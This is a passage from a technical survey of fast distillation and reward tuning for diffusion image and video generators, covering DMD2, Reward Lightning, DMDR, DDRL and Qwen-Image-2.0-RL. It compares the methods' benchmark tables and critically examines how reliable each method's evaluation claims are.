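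The two kinds of distribution matching are closely related. With the standard logistic loss, the optimal discriminator outputs log p_real(x) − log p_fake(x). Its gradient is s_real − s_fake, so the student gets the same update as in DMD. In the Gaussian example, this discriminator is ½ − x, which has a slope of −1 everywhere. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) uses this relation to combine the two methods.

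Adversarial losses fail in different ways. A discriminator that learns too fast becomes overconfident and gives the student little useful feedback, as *NitroFusion* notes. *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) describes extreme gradients when real and generated samples barely overlap. The adversarial loss also doesn't force the student to cover everything the teacher can make.

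### What DMD2 changed

The regression loss greatly increased the computation needed to train DMD. SDXL takes about five seconds to make one image, so generating the 12 million pairs for a large training run would take about 700 days on one A100 GPU, more than four times the computation for the rest of the training. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2024) introduced DMD2, which removed this loss. Removing it made training unstable, and the average brightness of the images rose and fell periodically.

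They traced this to a fake-score network that lagged behind the student. In the Gaussian example, suppose the student's mean has reached 0 but the fake-score network still models a mean of 1. The difference between the scores is still 1, so the student overshoots into negative values until the network catches up and the push reverses. Updating the fake-score network five times for each student update solved the problem. Ten updates were also stable but slowed training.

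DMD2 then adds a discriminator that compares the student's images with real photographs, because a student that learns only from the teacher can't correct the errors in the teacher's score. On ImageNet, removing the regression loss raised FID from 2.62 to 3.48, a smaller increase than in the 2023 experiment. The more frequent updates brought it back to 2.61, and the discriminator lowered it to 1.51.

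| ImageNet at 64 pixels | Network passes | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive distillation | 1 | 15.39 |
| Consistency model | 1 | 6.20 |
| DMD | 1 | 2.62 |
| DMD2 | 1 | 1.51 |
| DMD2, longer training | 1 | 1.28 |
| Teacher, ODE sampler | 511 | 2.32 |
| Teacher, SDE sampler | 511 | 1.36 |

Compressing SDXL into one step lost some quality, so DMD2 also supports several steps. The four-step student predicts a clean image, adds fresh noise at a lower level, and repeats. Earlier methods trained the later steps on noisy real images, which the student never receives as input when generating. DMD2 instead runs the student's first steps during training and trains it to continue from their output. It uses a single fake-score network for all four steps, whereas *Data-free Multistep Diffusion Distillation* (2026) estimates the score separately for each stage.

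Without the regression loss, distribution matching doesn't tie a particular noise to a particular image. But in *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?*, Li, Jones and colleagues (2026) found that students often keep the teacher's pairings. They measured the distance between the student's and teacher's outputs for the same noise, and compared it with the smallest distance that any re-pairing could achieve. For students trained without a regression loss or a discriminator, the measured distance exceeded this minimum by 4% on handwritten digits and 855% on a two-dimensional chessboard pattern. Both students started from their teachers' weights, so the starting point alone can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues suggest that a student has less freedom to rearrange its outputs in high dimensions, but they tested this mainly on digits. If large models also keep the pairings, a designer could preview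 an idea with the student and render it with the teacher from the same noise.

### Variety, and whether a student can beat its teacher

Yin and colleagues compared four-step students of SDXL from several families. They measured FID, agreement with the prompt (CLIP score), fine detail (patch FID) and diversity (the average LPIPS distance between four images for the same prompt).

| Model | Diversity | CLIP score | Patch FID | FID |
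|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, the teacher (100 passes) | 0.64 | 0.332 | 21.4 | 19.4 |
| SDXL-Lightning | 0.63 | 0.323 | 24.6 | 24.5 |
| DMD2 | 0.61 | 0.332 | 20.9 | 19.3 |
| Latent consistency model | 0.61 | 0.317 | 33.9 | 22.2 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.58 | 0.334 | 23.3 | 23.2 |

Every student generates less varied images than the teacher, though reward training reduces variety much more. SDXL-Lightning comes closest to the teacher's variety, but Yin and colleagues attribute part of this to images that don't follow the prompt.

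DMD2 roughly matches its teacher, SDXL, here with one twenty-fifth as many passes. The human preference results are hard to interpret because Yin and colleagues write that DMD2 beat SDXL on image quality for 24% of samples, yet they also rank it first in their study.

Whether a student exceeds its teacher depends partly on how the teacher samples. The one-step DMD2 student of Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored an FID of 8.35, better than the teacher's 8.59 with 50 ODE steps but worse than its 7.21 with 200 SDE steps. On ImageNet, the student beat the ODE teacher only after Yin and colleagues added a discriminator trained on real images. The improvement therefore seems to come from those images, which provide information the teacher doesn't have.

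FID can also be misleading. When Yin and colleagues trained the SDXL student with the discriminator alone, FID fell to 13.77, far better than the teacher's, but the CLIP score dropped to 0.307 and the images looked worse. Guidance deliberately moves the teacher away from the distribution of real photographs, and the discriminator pulls the student back towards it. Without the discriminator, FID rose to 26.90 and the images became oversaturated and too smooth. The weight on the discriminator therefore sets the balance between the variety of real photographs and the polish of guided samples.

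### Few-step models in 2026

Few-step students are now also a starting point for reward training. *On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) tunes Z-Image-Turbo, an image model that its developers had already distilled. (On-policy distillation, which trains a student on states that the student itself reaches, can also merge several specialist teachers into one model and need not reduce the number of steps.)

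*MeanFlowNFT* reports results for reward-trained average-velocity versions of two larger models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the video model Wan2.1. The Stable Diffusion version beat earlier reward-tuned few-step generators on six of eight measures. The Wan2.1 version scored 84.33 in four steps on VBench, a set of automatic video tests, compared with 82.57 in 50 steps for a reward-tuned version of LongCat-Video. The base models and reward training differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer steps, but it does show that a four-step model can compete with a 50-step one on a standard benchmark.

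Distillation may still do harm even when a model scores well on benchmarks after reward training. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Lightning* that distillation inevitably distorts what the teacher had learned about human preferences, so they train for speed and preference together.

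## Reward Lightning and related methods: training for speed and preference together

A developer who wants a fast, well-liked model can distil it and then tune it for reward, or do the reverse. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning*, tried both orders on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Tuning the full-step model first raised its HPSv2.1 score to 31.06, but distillation then lowered it to 30.42. Distilling first led to the highest reward of any approach on training prompts, but the reward stalled on test prompts, and the score on DPG-Bench, which tests whether images follow long, detailed prompts, fell sharply.

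Training for speed and preference together gave an HPSv2.1 score of 31.42, only slightly better than preference tuning alone. The stronger argument for joint training is that generating training images took about a tenth of the time, because the model being tuned needed only a few steps.

Simply adding the distillation and reward losses gives a compromise at best. *ReDiF* (2025) points out that the two goals conflict by construction, since the teacher lacks the property that the reward favours. Computing the two signals in different spaces adds a further conflict, and Cheng and colleagues designed Reward Lightning, their method for fast video generation, to remove it.

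### Why a pixel reward and a latent loss pull apart

Video models generate compressed latents, which a decoder turns into frames. Let z be the clean latent that the generator produces, D the decoder, R a reward model that looks at pixels and d a discriminator that looks at latents. The generator's weights then receive two gradients:

reward: (∂z/∂θ)ᵀ (∂D/∂z)ᵀ ∇R

distillation: (∂z/∂θ)ᵀ ∇d

The reward signal passes through the decoder and a reward model trained on clean frames, while the distillation signal comes from a different network that judges noisy latents. Improving one score won't necessarily improve the other, especially early in training, when few-step videos are too blurred for the reward model to judge reliably.

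Cheng and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients over 1,000 iterations. If the gradients have the same length and training adds them, each objective improves (1 + cosine) times as fast as it would alone.

| Set-up | Cosine | Rate for each objective |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel reward, separate networks | −0.14 | 0.86 |
| Latent reward, separate networks | −0.06 | 0.94 |
| Latent reward, shared network | 0.41 | 1.41 |

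The conflict with a pixel reward is mild by this measure. Computing the reward on latents instead removes about half of it, and most of that reduction comes from sharing a network.

### One frozen backbone with two heads

The shared network is a reward model built from Wan2.2-14B, a video diffusion model. It extracts features from a noisy latent, and a small head turns them into a score, with the noise level determining which features matter.

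The reward model is trained on 64,390 pairs of videos. Most pairs compare two generated videos, but 12,000 pair a real video with a generated one, and 5,000 pair a many-step video with a few-step one. The real or many-step video always counts as the winner. These pairs are easy to judge, so the loss stops decreasing once the gap between their scores exceeds the average gap on harder pairs. Without this limit, agreement with human choices on a separate benchmark fell from 72% to 62%. The best pixel-based reward model in the comparison reached 61%.

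One iteration of generator training goes as follows:

1. The generator runs from noise to t = 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 without storing gradients, then jumps to a clean latent.
2. The program adds fresh noise to this latent and to the latent of a real video, and the frozen backbone extracts features from both.
3. A discriminator head, which starts as a copy of the reward head, learns to tell the two apart.
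4. The frozen reward head scores the generated video, and the generator updates to raise the discriminator's score plus λ times the reward.

The copying makes the gradient result harder to interpret. The reward head had already learned to score real videos above generated ones, so the two heads partly measure the same thing. Some of the agreement between their gradients comes from this overlap and doesn't show that shared features make realism and preference compatible.

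The weight λ should hold the reward back until the videos look realistic:

λ = exp( −max(0, L_D − 0.5)² )

where L_D is the discriminator's loss, smoothed over time. Cheng and colleagues describe this loss as high when fakes are obvious and close to 0.5 when they are convincing. The hinge loss they use behaves the other way round. It is 0 when the discriminator separates the videos perfectly and at least 1 when it can't separate them at all, which would make λ at most 0.78. The schedule did help, raising the image-to-video score on VBench from 92.7 with a constant λ = 1 to 95.3, but the stated reason can't be the right one.

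### What Reward Lightning achieved

The table shows overall VBench scores for models built on Wan2.2, and the votes of five expert evaluators who compared the other models' videos with those from the four-step Reward Lightning model. The remaining votes were ties. PRFL is a version of Wan2.2 tuned with a latent reward, TurboDiffusion uses distillation alone, and FlashDMD and DMDR (the joint method of Jiang, Liu and colleagues) combine distillation with a reward.

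| Model | Network passes | Text to video | Image to video | Reward Lightning wins / loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 80 | 84.2 | 92.9 | 30% / 26% |
| PRFL | 80 | 85.7 | 94.9 | 27% / 25% |
| TurboDiffusion | 4 | 83.5 | 92.5 | 45% / 23% |
| FlashDMD | 4 | 82.4 | 92.6 | 45% / 22% |
| DMDR | 4 | 84.6 | 93.3 | 41% / 24% |
| Reward Lightning | 4 | 85.8 | 95.3 | – |
| Reward Lightning | 1 | 82.4 | 91.9 | – |

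Neither VBench nor the evaluators supplied the training reward, so these gains do not come only from overfitting to that reward. The votes suggest that four passes give roughly the same quality as 80. Distinguishing the margin over Wan2.2 from a tie would take nearly 2,000 comparisons, and the motion score in text-to-video generation was still lower, at 77.5 against 79.6.

Reward Lightning's lead over the other joint methods is harder to interpret because the training budgets differed. Reward Lightning trained for 2,000 steps with 64 videos per step, or 128,000 videos, while the reproduced DMDR and FlashDMD models each trained for 3,000 steps with four videos per step, or 12,000. The reproduced DMDR model also used an image reward that scored only the first frame. The comparison of training orders has a similar weakness. Distilling first scored 92.6 and tuning first scored 93.2, but the figures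 for distilling first are identical to FlashDMD's, so that row seems to reflect a different method as well as a different order.

In the most useful comparison, evaluators preferred Reward Lightning in 42% of cases and a version without its reward model in 19%. This is good evidence that the reward model helps, but not that it has to share a backbone with the discriminator.

A latent reward model works with only one compression scheme, so a developer who switches to another has to train a new reward model, whereas a pixel-based one could still be used.

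### DMDR: the teacher as a restraint

DMDR keeps the reward in pixel space and relies on distillation to limit the damage. Its generator minimises

L = L_DMD + λ L_reward

where L_DMD is the distribution matching loss. That loss approximates the KL divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's. The sum is therefore close to the familiar objective of reward minus a KL penalty, with the full-step teacher as the reference and β = 1/λ. Tuning after distillation would instead anchor the model to the student, which has already lost some of the teacher's variety.

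Jiang, Liu and colleagues varied λ to see how much reward the teacher could restrain:

| λ | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | DPG-Bench (not trained on) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.7 | 85.2 |
| 0.5 | 32.1 | 85.3 |
| 1.0 | 32.9 | 85.0 |
| 2.0 | 32.8 | 82.5 |

At λ = 2, the extra weight bought no more reward and prompt-following fell sharply. The restraint works only if someone tunes it.

A reward is unreliable while the student's images are still poor, so DMDR begins with a gentler stage. It multiplies each image's distribution matching gradient by exp(r/β), with β set to the highest reward in the batch. For positive rewards, the best image counts at most 2.7 times as much as the worst. This sped up early progress, but the reward then levelled off. That may be because the gradient is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, whatever the weights, so weighting changes how the student approaches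 the teacher but still leaves the teacher as the endpoint.

The final four-step model slightly beat its teacher on two tests it had not trained on, GenEval (0.65 against 0.62) and DPG-Bench (85.3 against 84.1), although its scores for counting and position fell. Its gains were larger on HPSv2.1, which was a training reward. Variety, measured by LPIPS, dropped from 0.684 to 0.566 with distillation alone and to 0.555 when the reward was added, so distillation caused most of the loss. The DMDR paper supports its method with automatic scores and sample images. The votes in the Reward Lightning study were on a rival group's reproduction of DMDR.

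Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDMD*, also got worse results when they reproduced DMDR on the same base model. They measured a PickScore of 21.7 for DMDR, below the 22.1 of DMD2, which uses no reward. Jiang, Liu and colleagues had reported 22.5 for DMDR and 21.8 for DMD2. Both groups reproduced their competitors' methods themselves, so the ranking may depend on settings.

Dong and colleagues attribute the problem to conflict between the gradients. Their alternative scores the distillation update's target image rather than the student's current image. If the target scores higher than the current image, training follows the update more strongly, and if it scores lower, training pushes away from it. Their model reached a PickScore of 22.5 without a separate warm-up stage. *Joint Alignment and Distillation for Video Generation via Sample-Guided Distribution Matching* (2026) goes further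 by expressing the preference as a target distribution, so that both goals produce gradients of the same form.

### MeanFlowNFT: rewards for average velocities

*MeanFlowNFT* distils first and then adapts the reward training to the student. The difficulty is that a MeanFlow student predicts the average velocity u over an interval, whereas DiffusionNFT's loss assumes the velocity v at a single moment. Putting u straight into that loss adds an unwanted term to the optimum:

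( (2α − 1)/b ) · (v − u)

Here α is the average score r, between 0 and 1, of the images that could have produced the noisy input, and b is DiffusionNFT's mixing coefficient. With b = 0.1 and α = 0.55, the factor is 1, and the error replaces the average velocity with the instantaneous one. A single step from pure noise at that velocity produces the blurry average image, so the reward training would undo the distillation.

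The remedy is to convert the network's output before applying the loss. For an interval from t down to s, the method computes

V_θ = u_θ + (t − s) du/dt

and trains V_θ, while the sampler goes on using u_θ. The program estimates the derivative from the old model and uses the same value for the old and new predictions. When each had its own derivative, the reward rose briefly and then collapsed.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this raised the four-step student's ImageReward from 1.11 to 1.45, compared with 1.24 for the direct substitution. Text accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.65 without any text reward, though a 40-step DiffusionNFT model reached 0.91. Three of the eight reported measures were also used as training rewards, and the evidence again comes from automatic metrics.

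Most of the four-step video student's lead over the 50-step LongCat-Video model also came before reward training. The student already scored 83.71 on VBench, and reward training added only 0.6 points.

### Learning from the few-step model's own path

Developers often receive a distilled model without its training recipe, and they may want to teach it a new style or subject. Ordinary fine-tuning can badly damage such a model. In *D-OPSD*, Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Z-Image-Turbo on anime pictures with the flow-matching loss, and its GenEval score fell from 0.75 to 0.16. That loss trains the model on noised versions of real pictures, which the model does not encounter during its eight-step sampling. With so few steps, there is little chance to correct an error.

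On-policy self-distillation trains on the states that the sampler visits. The student receives only the caption and generates an image in its usual eight steps. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, receives both the caption and the target picture. At each noisy image along the student's path, training moves the student's velocity towards the teacher's. The method needs no reward model, but it works only if the model can already imitate a picture included in the prompt.

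The GenEval score stayed at 0.72, and human raters preferred the results to those of the base model. Tuning the full-step model and distilling it again scored 0.61 and took 3,120 GPU-hours, compared with 1,918 for self-distillation. The comparison includes all the compute, but the second distillation used a public recipe instead of the one behind Z-Image-Turbo, which may explain part of the quality gap.

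*On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models* adds a reward to self-distillation. A slowly updated copy of the student generates an image and predicts the clean result from a late, nearly noise-free step. The method moves this prediction a short, fixed distance along the reward gradient to make a better target, and the opposite way to make a worse one. The student is then trained toward the better target and away from the worse one. The reward gradient never passes through the student, which saves memory.

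With 100 updates for every method, this method improved Z-Image-Turbo on all ten rewards tested, while DiffusionNFT made it worse on eight. *MeanFlowNFT* also reports that DiffusionNFT was unstable on distilled models, so the problem probably isn't specific to one set-up. The new method used 63% fewer GPU-hours than DiffusionNFT for the same number of updates. In blinded comparisons, people preferred it to each competing method, by up to 26 percentage points (over ReFL). However, the largest score gains came from models tested on the same reward used to train them.

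In *VaRL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtain a fast model as a by-product of reward tuning. While tuning a full-step model, they train a student to jump from any point on that model's current path to the finished image, and they backpropagate the reward through that jump. They then average the two models' weights to get a single generator that works in four or eight steps, with no separate distillation. They describe its quality as competitive, but their human comparisons for video used the 20-step model, so the fast model's quality is less well supported than the preference gains.

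## DDRL on Cosmos: reinforcement learning for video generators

The methods for tuning image models carry over to video with little change to the mathematics, but videos take far more compute to generate than images and are harder to judge. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives compute estimates for Wan2.1-1.3B, a small open video model. One training iteration with 256 clips takes an estimated 13.5 GPU-hours with Flow-GRPO and 14.5 with DanceGRPO, or more than three GPU-minutes per clip. A full DanceGRPO run would take about 6,200 GPU-hours.

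Researchers at Stanford and NVIDIA developed data-regularised reinforcement learning (DDRL) to stop reward training from producing videos that score well but look worse than the base model's. Their experiments took about a million GPU-hours.

### Clips that score well by standing still

A video has to stay consistent from frame to frame, and small errors in single frames can build up over a long clip. Li and colleagues note in their survey of video models that goals such as stability and expressive motion can conflict. A model can most easily avoid jerky motion and changing faces by generating very little movement.

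Choi and colleagues tuned Wan2.1-1.3B with three mixtures of rewards, using a loss closely related to DiffusionNFT's. VideoAlign is a reward model with separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt. HPSv3 is a successor to HPSv2. VBench's dynamic degree measures how much the videos move.

| Training reward | Dynamic degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model without guidance) | 54.2 | 76.0 |
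| VideoAlign, all three scores | 2.8 | 71.0 |
| VideoAlign motion and text scores, HPSv3 | 5.6 | 80.4 |
| The same with a reward for movement | 75.0 | 84.1 |

The first two mixtures removed almost all movement, even though both included a score for motion quality. With the second, the overall VBench score still rose because dynamic degree is only one of seven quality measures that feed into it. The added reward uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames. VBench also computes dynamic degree from optical flow, so the increase to 75.0 comes partly from training on nearly the same measure that the test uses.

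Rewards designed for still images can cause the same problem. In *Reward-Forcing* (2026), scoring random frames with ImageReward instead of only the last frame cut the degree of motion by more than ten percentage points. According to *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), reward training also made LongCat-Video produce static clips, which its developers countered by combining several rewards.

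A clip can also move in the wrong way. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes clips that play at a normal frame rate but look like slow motion, and adds a reward for natural speed. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video model to solve mazes, with a vision-language model as the judge. The tuned model produced clips of an agent following plausible but incorrect paths. Training was more stable with a rule that gave credit for each part of the correct path.

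### VideoReward: separate scores for look, motion and prompt

VideoAlign is the project name of VideoReward, a reward model that Liu, Liu and colleagues built shortly before developing Flow-GRPO and described in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025). They generated 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts with 12 video models. Professional annotators then compared 182,000 pairs, judging visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt separately.

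Annotators could also declare a tie. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties, and the version that Liu and colleagues trained without them often gave tied videos clearly different scores. Their extended model gives

P(A beats B) = σ( r_A − r_B − log θ )

and the same formula with A and B swapped for a win by B. The remaining probability goes to a tie. They set θ = 5, so two videos with equal rewards tie 67% of the time and each wins 17%. With a reward gap of 2, the better video wins 60% of the time, ties 38% and loses 3%.

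A second problem was that the same video could get a different visual score when paired with a different prompt. VideoReward is a language model that reads the video and then the prompt, and each word or marker can use only what came before it. Liu and colleagues put the markers for visual and motion quality between the video and the prompt, so the prompt cannot affect those two scores. The marker for prompt agreement comes after the prompt.

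On pairs of videos from modern generators, excluding ties, VideoReward agreed with people's overall choices 73.6% of the time, compared with 67.6% for VisionReward, the best earlier model. VideoScore, another earlier model, agreed 71.7% of the time on older, two-second clips but only 50.2% of the time on modern ones, no better than guessing. A video reward model can evidently become outdated as generators improve.

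### Flow-DPO and the weight on noisy steps

Liu and colleagues used VideoReward to label preference pairs for Flow-DPO, a version of Diffusion-DPO for flow-matching models. When the noising path is a straight line, the squared error in the predicted noise is (1 − t)² times the squared error in the velocity. Translating the Diffusion-DPO loss directly therefore replaces β with β(1 − t)², so the penalty for moving away from the reference model vanishes near pure noise (t = 1). Liu and colleagues also tried a constant β.

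The table shows how often VideoReward scored each tuned model's video above the pretrained model's.

| Method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Prompt agreement | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 76% | 46% | 82.3 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 59% | 70% | 48% | 82.3 |
| Flow-DPO, β(1 − t)² | 88% | 91% | 28% | 80.9 |
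| Flow-DPO, constant β | 91% | 81% | 68% | 83.4 |

With the direct translation, the videos looked better and moved more smoothly according to VideoReward, but followed the prompt much less closely. The constant β improved all three scores. These win rates overstate the improvement, since VideoReward both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, and the VBench total rose by only 0.2 points. Human evaluators did prefer the Flow-DPO model to the pretrained one. Liu and colleagues also warn that too much training badly degraded quality, and they used LoRA to limit this.

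Separate scores also let users choose how to balance them without retraining. Liu and colleagues trained a second reward model on noisy latents and added its gradient to the velocity during sampling. When they weighted only visual and motion quality, the guided videos won 86% and 93% of comparisons on those two scores but only 27% on prompt agreement.

### DanceGRPO: an early test at scale

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied group-relative advantages to four base models, including the text-to-video model HunyuanVideo and the image-to-video model SkyReels-I2V. Unlike Flow-GRPO, which appeared at about the same time, DanceGRPO has no KL penalty. It trains on a random 60% of the denoising steps, and all the videos in a group start from the same noise. Giving each video its own noise made training unstable and led to reward hacking.

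The experiments used five rewards: image aesthetics, agreement between image and text, video aesthetics, video motion quality, and a yes-or-no reward for passing a threshold. The reward models use different scales, so the program calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages.

For video, Xue and colleagues settled on VideoAlign after finding VideoScore and VisionReward too unstable or inaccurate. They dropped VideoAlign's score for prompt agreement because it was also unstable. They trained HunyuanVideo on 64 H800 GPUs, using clips at 480 by 480 pixels.

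They report that visual quality rose by 56%, from 4.51 to 7.03, and motion quality by 181%, from 1.37 to 3.85. These percentages are misleading because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, and both scores rose by about 2.5 points. On SkyReels-I2V they trained only for motion quality, since the input image largely fixes how the video looks, and report a gain of 91%.

These scores come from the reward model used in training. For each video model, human artists also compared outputs for 200 prompts and consistently preferred the tuned model, which is better evidence that the method can improve videos.

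### Why a KL penalty can miss the damage

In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO to Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's model for physically plausible video. Both methods raised the reward but made the videos worse. After 256 training iterations, DanceGRPO's videos were garish and often didn't match the prompt, while Flow-GRPO's were blurred and jittery. In blind votes against the base model, DanceGRPO and two versions of Flow-GRPO each won 4% to 8% of comparisons and lost 32% to 84%.

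Ye and colleagues blame the way these methods keep the model near its starting point. DanceGRPO relies on shared starting noise. Flow-GRPO uses a KL penalty, which compares the tuned and reference models' predictions on noisy videos that the tuned model has produced. As training pushes the tuned model towards high rewards, these videos become unlike anything the reference model was trained on, so its predictions on them are unreliable. The two models also started with the same weights, so they may make similar mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. The penalty would then be small even though both predictions lead to a bad video.

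Increasing the penalty to β = 0.1, ten times the value in the main experiments, didn't solve the problem. The KL divergence from the reference model levelled off midway through training, but noisy textures still appeared later.

### Replacing the penalty with the diffusion loss

DDRL measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the data to the model. This forward KL divergence equals the ordinary diffusion loss on real videos, apart from a constant, so training can compare the model's predictions with known targets instead of a reference model's predictions.

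Simply reversing the KL divergence would change the optimum. To correct for this, Ye and colleagues transform the reward and maximise, for each prompt,

J(p) = E_p[ −e^(−(r − Z)/β) ] − KL( p_data ‖ p )

where Z = β log E_data[ e^(r/β) ] is a kind of average reward. To find the best p, set the derivative with respect to the probability of each video to a constant μ, which keeps the total probability at one:

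−e^(−(r(x) − Z)/β) + p_data(x)/p(x) = μ

With μ = 0, this gives

p(x) = p_data(x) e^((r(x) − Z)/β)

and the definition of Z ensures that these probabilities sum to one. The result is the reward-weighted distribution, with the training data in place of the reference model. In the earlier example with images A, B and C and β = 1, it gives the familiar 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With the untransformed reward, the optimum would be 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57.

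However, the algorithm that Ye and colleagues actually run leaves out the transformation, to keep reward scales comparable with those of other methods. At each selected denoising step, it minimises

‖ε_θ(x̃_t, t, c) − ε‖² − A log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

Here x̃_t is a real video with noise added, x_t comes from a generated video, and A is the group-relative advantage divided by β. The first term is the diffusion loss and the second is a policy gradient. This objective is closer to the simple reversal than to the one in the proof, so the exact guarantee doesn't apply to the experiments.

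Like the divergence that Diffusion-DPO minimises, the forward KL divergence does little to stop a model from sometimes generating something that isn't in the data. A model that matches the data 90% of the time and produces nonsense the other 10% has a divergence of only −log 0.9, or about 0.1. DDRL therefore relies on the reward to make such outputs rare.

### What the voters preferred

Ye and colleagues tested DDRL on versions of Cosmos2.5 with 2 and 14 billion parameters, using 256 and 1,024 H100 GPUs, plus another 512 GPUs to calculate rewards. Each iteration generated eight videos for each of 16 prompts, with 93 frames per video at about 1280 by 720 pixels. They stopped every method after 128 iterations because the competing methods deteriorated with longer training, and spent over 15% of the computation finding good settings for those methods.

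Fifteen researchers compared pairs of videos without knowing which method had made them, and cast about 9,600 votes. The table covers the models trained on the average of the three VideoAlign scores. DDRL's lead is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| Model and task | Reward: base | Reward: DanceGRPO | Reward: Flow-GRPO | Reward: DDRL | DDRL's lead over base / DanceGRPO / Flow-GRPO |
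|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, text to video | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 22.9 / 10.5 / 6.7 |
| 2B, image to video | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 4.2 / 6.4 / 13.0 |
| 14B, text to video | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 8.4 / 4.9 / 6.7 |
| 14B, image to video | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 12.5 / 5.9 / 11.6 |

DanceGRPO reached the highest reward in three of the four rows, but voters preferred DDRL in all four. The separate scores help explain why. On text-to-video generation with the 2B model, DanceGRPO raised visual and motion quality the most but lowered prompt agreement from 1.69 to 1.50. DDRL raised all three scores and brought prompt agreement to 1.76.

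DDRL also led every comparison when the training reward came from VBench, making 24 leads out of 24. Each comparison had about 400 votes on average, and if half were ties, the margin of error would be about seven points. Thirteen of the leads are smaller than that, so the consistency is more convincing than most of the individual results. About half the voters co-wrote the study, and they might have recognised DanceGRPO's strong colours even without labels.

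The VBench reward averaged five scores for subject consistency, background consistency, motion smoothness, aesthetics and image quality. A nearly static clip can score well on all five. Training on real videos should discourage such clips, but Ye and colleagues don't report dynamic degree, so the scores don't show whether DDRL preserved movement.

DDRL can also use synthetic data. In a text-rendering test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Ye and colleagues calculated the diffusion loss on images generated by the base model. Text accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.82, slightly below Flow-GRPO's 0.85, but DDRL led Flow-GRPO by 22 points in human votes. Flow-GRPO tended to simplify the picture around large, central lettering.

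### How the training stages fit together

DDRL's loss combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so Ye and colleagues tried skipping the separate fine-tuning stage. DDRL reached similar rewards whether it started from the pretrained model or from one fine-tuned for 20,000 iterations, with diffusion losses of 0.119 and 0.121 respectively. They did not collect human votes for this comparison.

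Xue, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation*, keep the stages separate:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on selected videos makes the model more reliable and gives reinforcement learning a stable starting point.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the model with four rewards, for video aesthetics, the look of individual frames, motion quality and prompt agreement. To save computation, each prompt's group gets random noise at only one denoising step and trains on that step.
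3. A language model learns to rewrite users' prompts, using rewards for prompt agreement, video aesthetics and a valid format. The video model stays frozen.
4. Distillation produces a faster model that generates frames in order.

The last stage has to change how the model generates video as well as how many steps it takes. The original model processes all frames together, so viewers can't see the beginning of a clip until the whole clip is finished. Distribution matching distillation first produces a few-step model of the same kind. A second model then learns to predict each part of the clip from earlier frames only. Finally, this second model trains on its own generated sequences, because a model that has seen only perfect earlier frames can't handle its own accumulated errors. Joint methods such as Reward Lightning instead train for speed and reward together.

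Human artists compared pairs of videos from successive versions of an internal model, rating one as better, the same or worse. Reinforcement learning improved the overall result by 31%, and prompt rewriting added another 20%. Prompt agreement improved much less than visual and motion quality, which Xue, Fu and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate reward model.

They give no separate results for fine-tuning or distillation and did not test the stages in other orders. They also list "refusal cascades" and "incoherent reasoning" among the failures that fine-tuning removes, though these are problems of language models rather than video generators. *TeleBoost* (2026), a report on another video system, gives some support for fine-tuning first. Its developers found that later reinforcement learning and preference optimisation depended heavily on the quality of the fine-tuned model.

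## Qwen-Image-2.0-RL: a full pipeline for a released image model

Qwen-Image-2.0 is an image model from Alibaba that generates pictures from text and edits existing ones. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (June 2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues describe how they tuned it to human preferences. They built five reward models, trained one copy of the model for generation and another for editing, and then merged the two by distillation.

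*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier stages. Pretraining ran for 950,000 steps, with 4,000 to 32,000 images per step, while the resolution rose from 256 to 2,048 pixels. Edits made up a tenth of the examples at first and three tenths later. Supervised fine-tuning on strictly filtered images added only about 10,000 steps. A separate language model rewrites users' prompts, as in the video pipeline of Xue, Fu and colleagues.

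### Five rewards

| Reward | Task | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt agreement | Generation | Objects and their number first, then attributes, positions and actions |
| Aesthetics | Generation | Composition, lighting, texture and coherence |
| Portrait | Generation | Facial proportions, skin, hair, fingers and attractiveness |
| Editing instruction | Editing | The main request, secondary requirements and a coherent result |
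| Face identity | Editing | Whether the person still looks like the same person |

All but the face-identity reward come from fine-tuned vision-language models of Alibaba's Qwen family, which reason about an image and then grade it from 1 to 5. The reward is the average grade, weighted by the probability p that the model gives to each grade s:

R(x, c) = Σ s · p(s | x, c)

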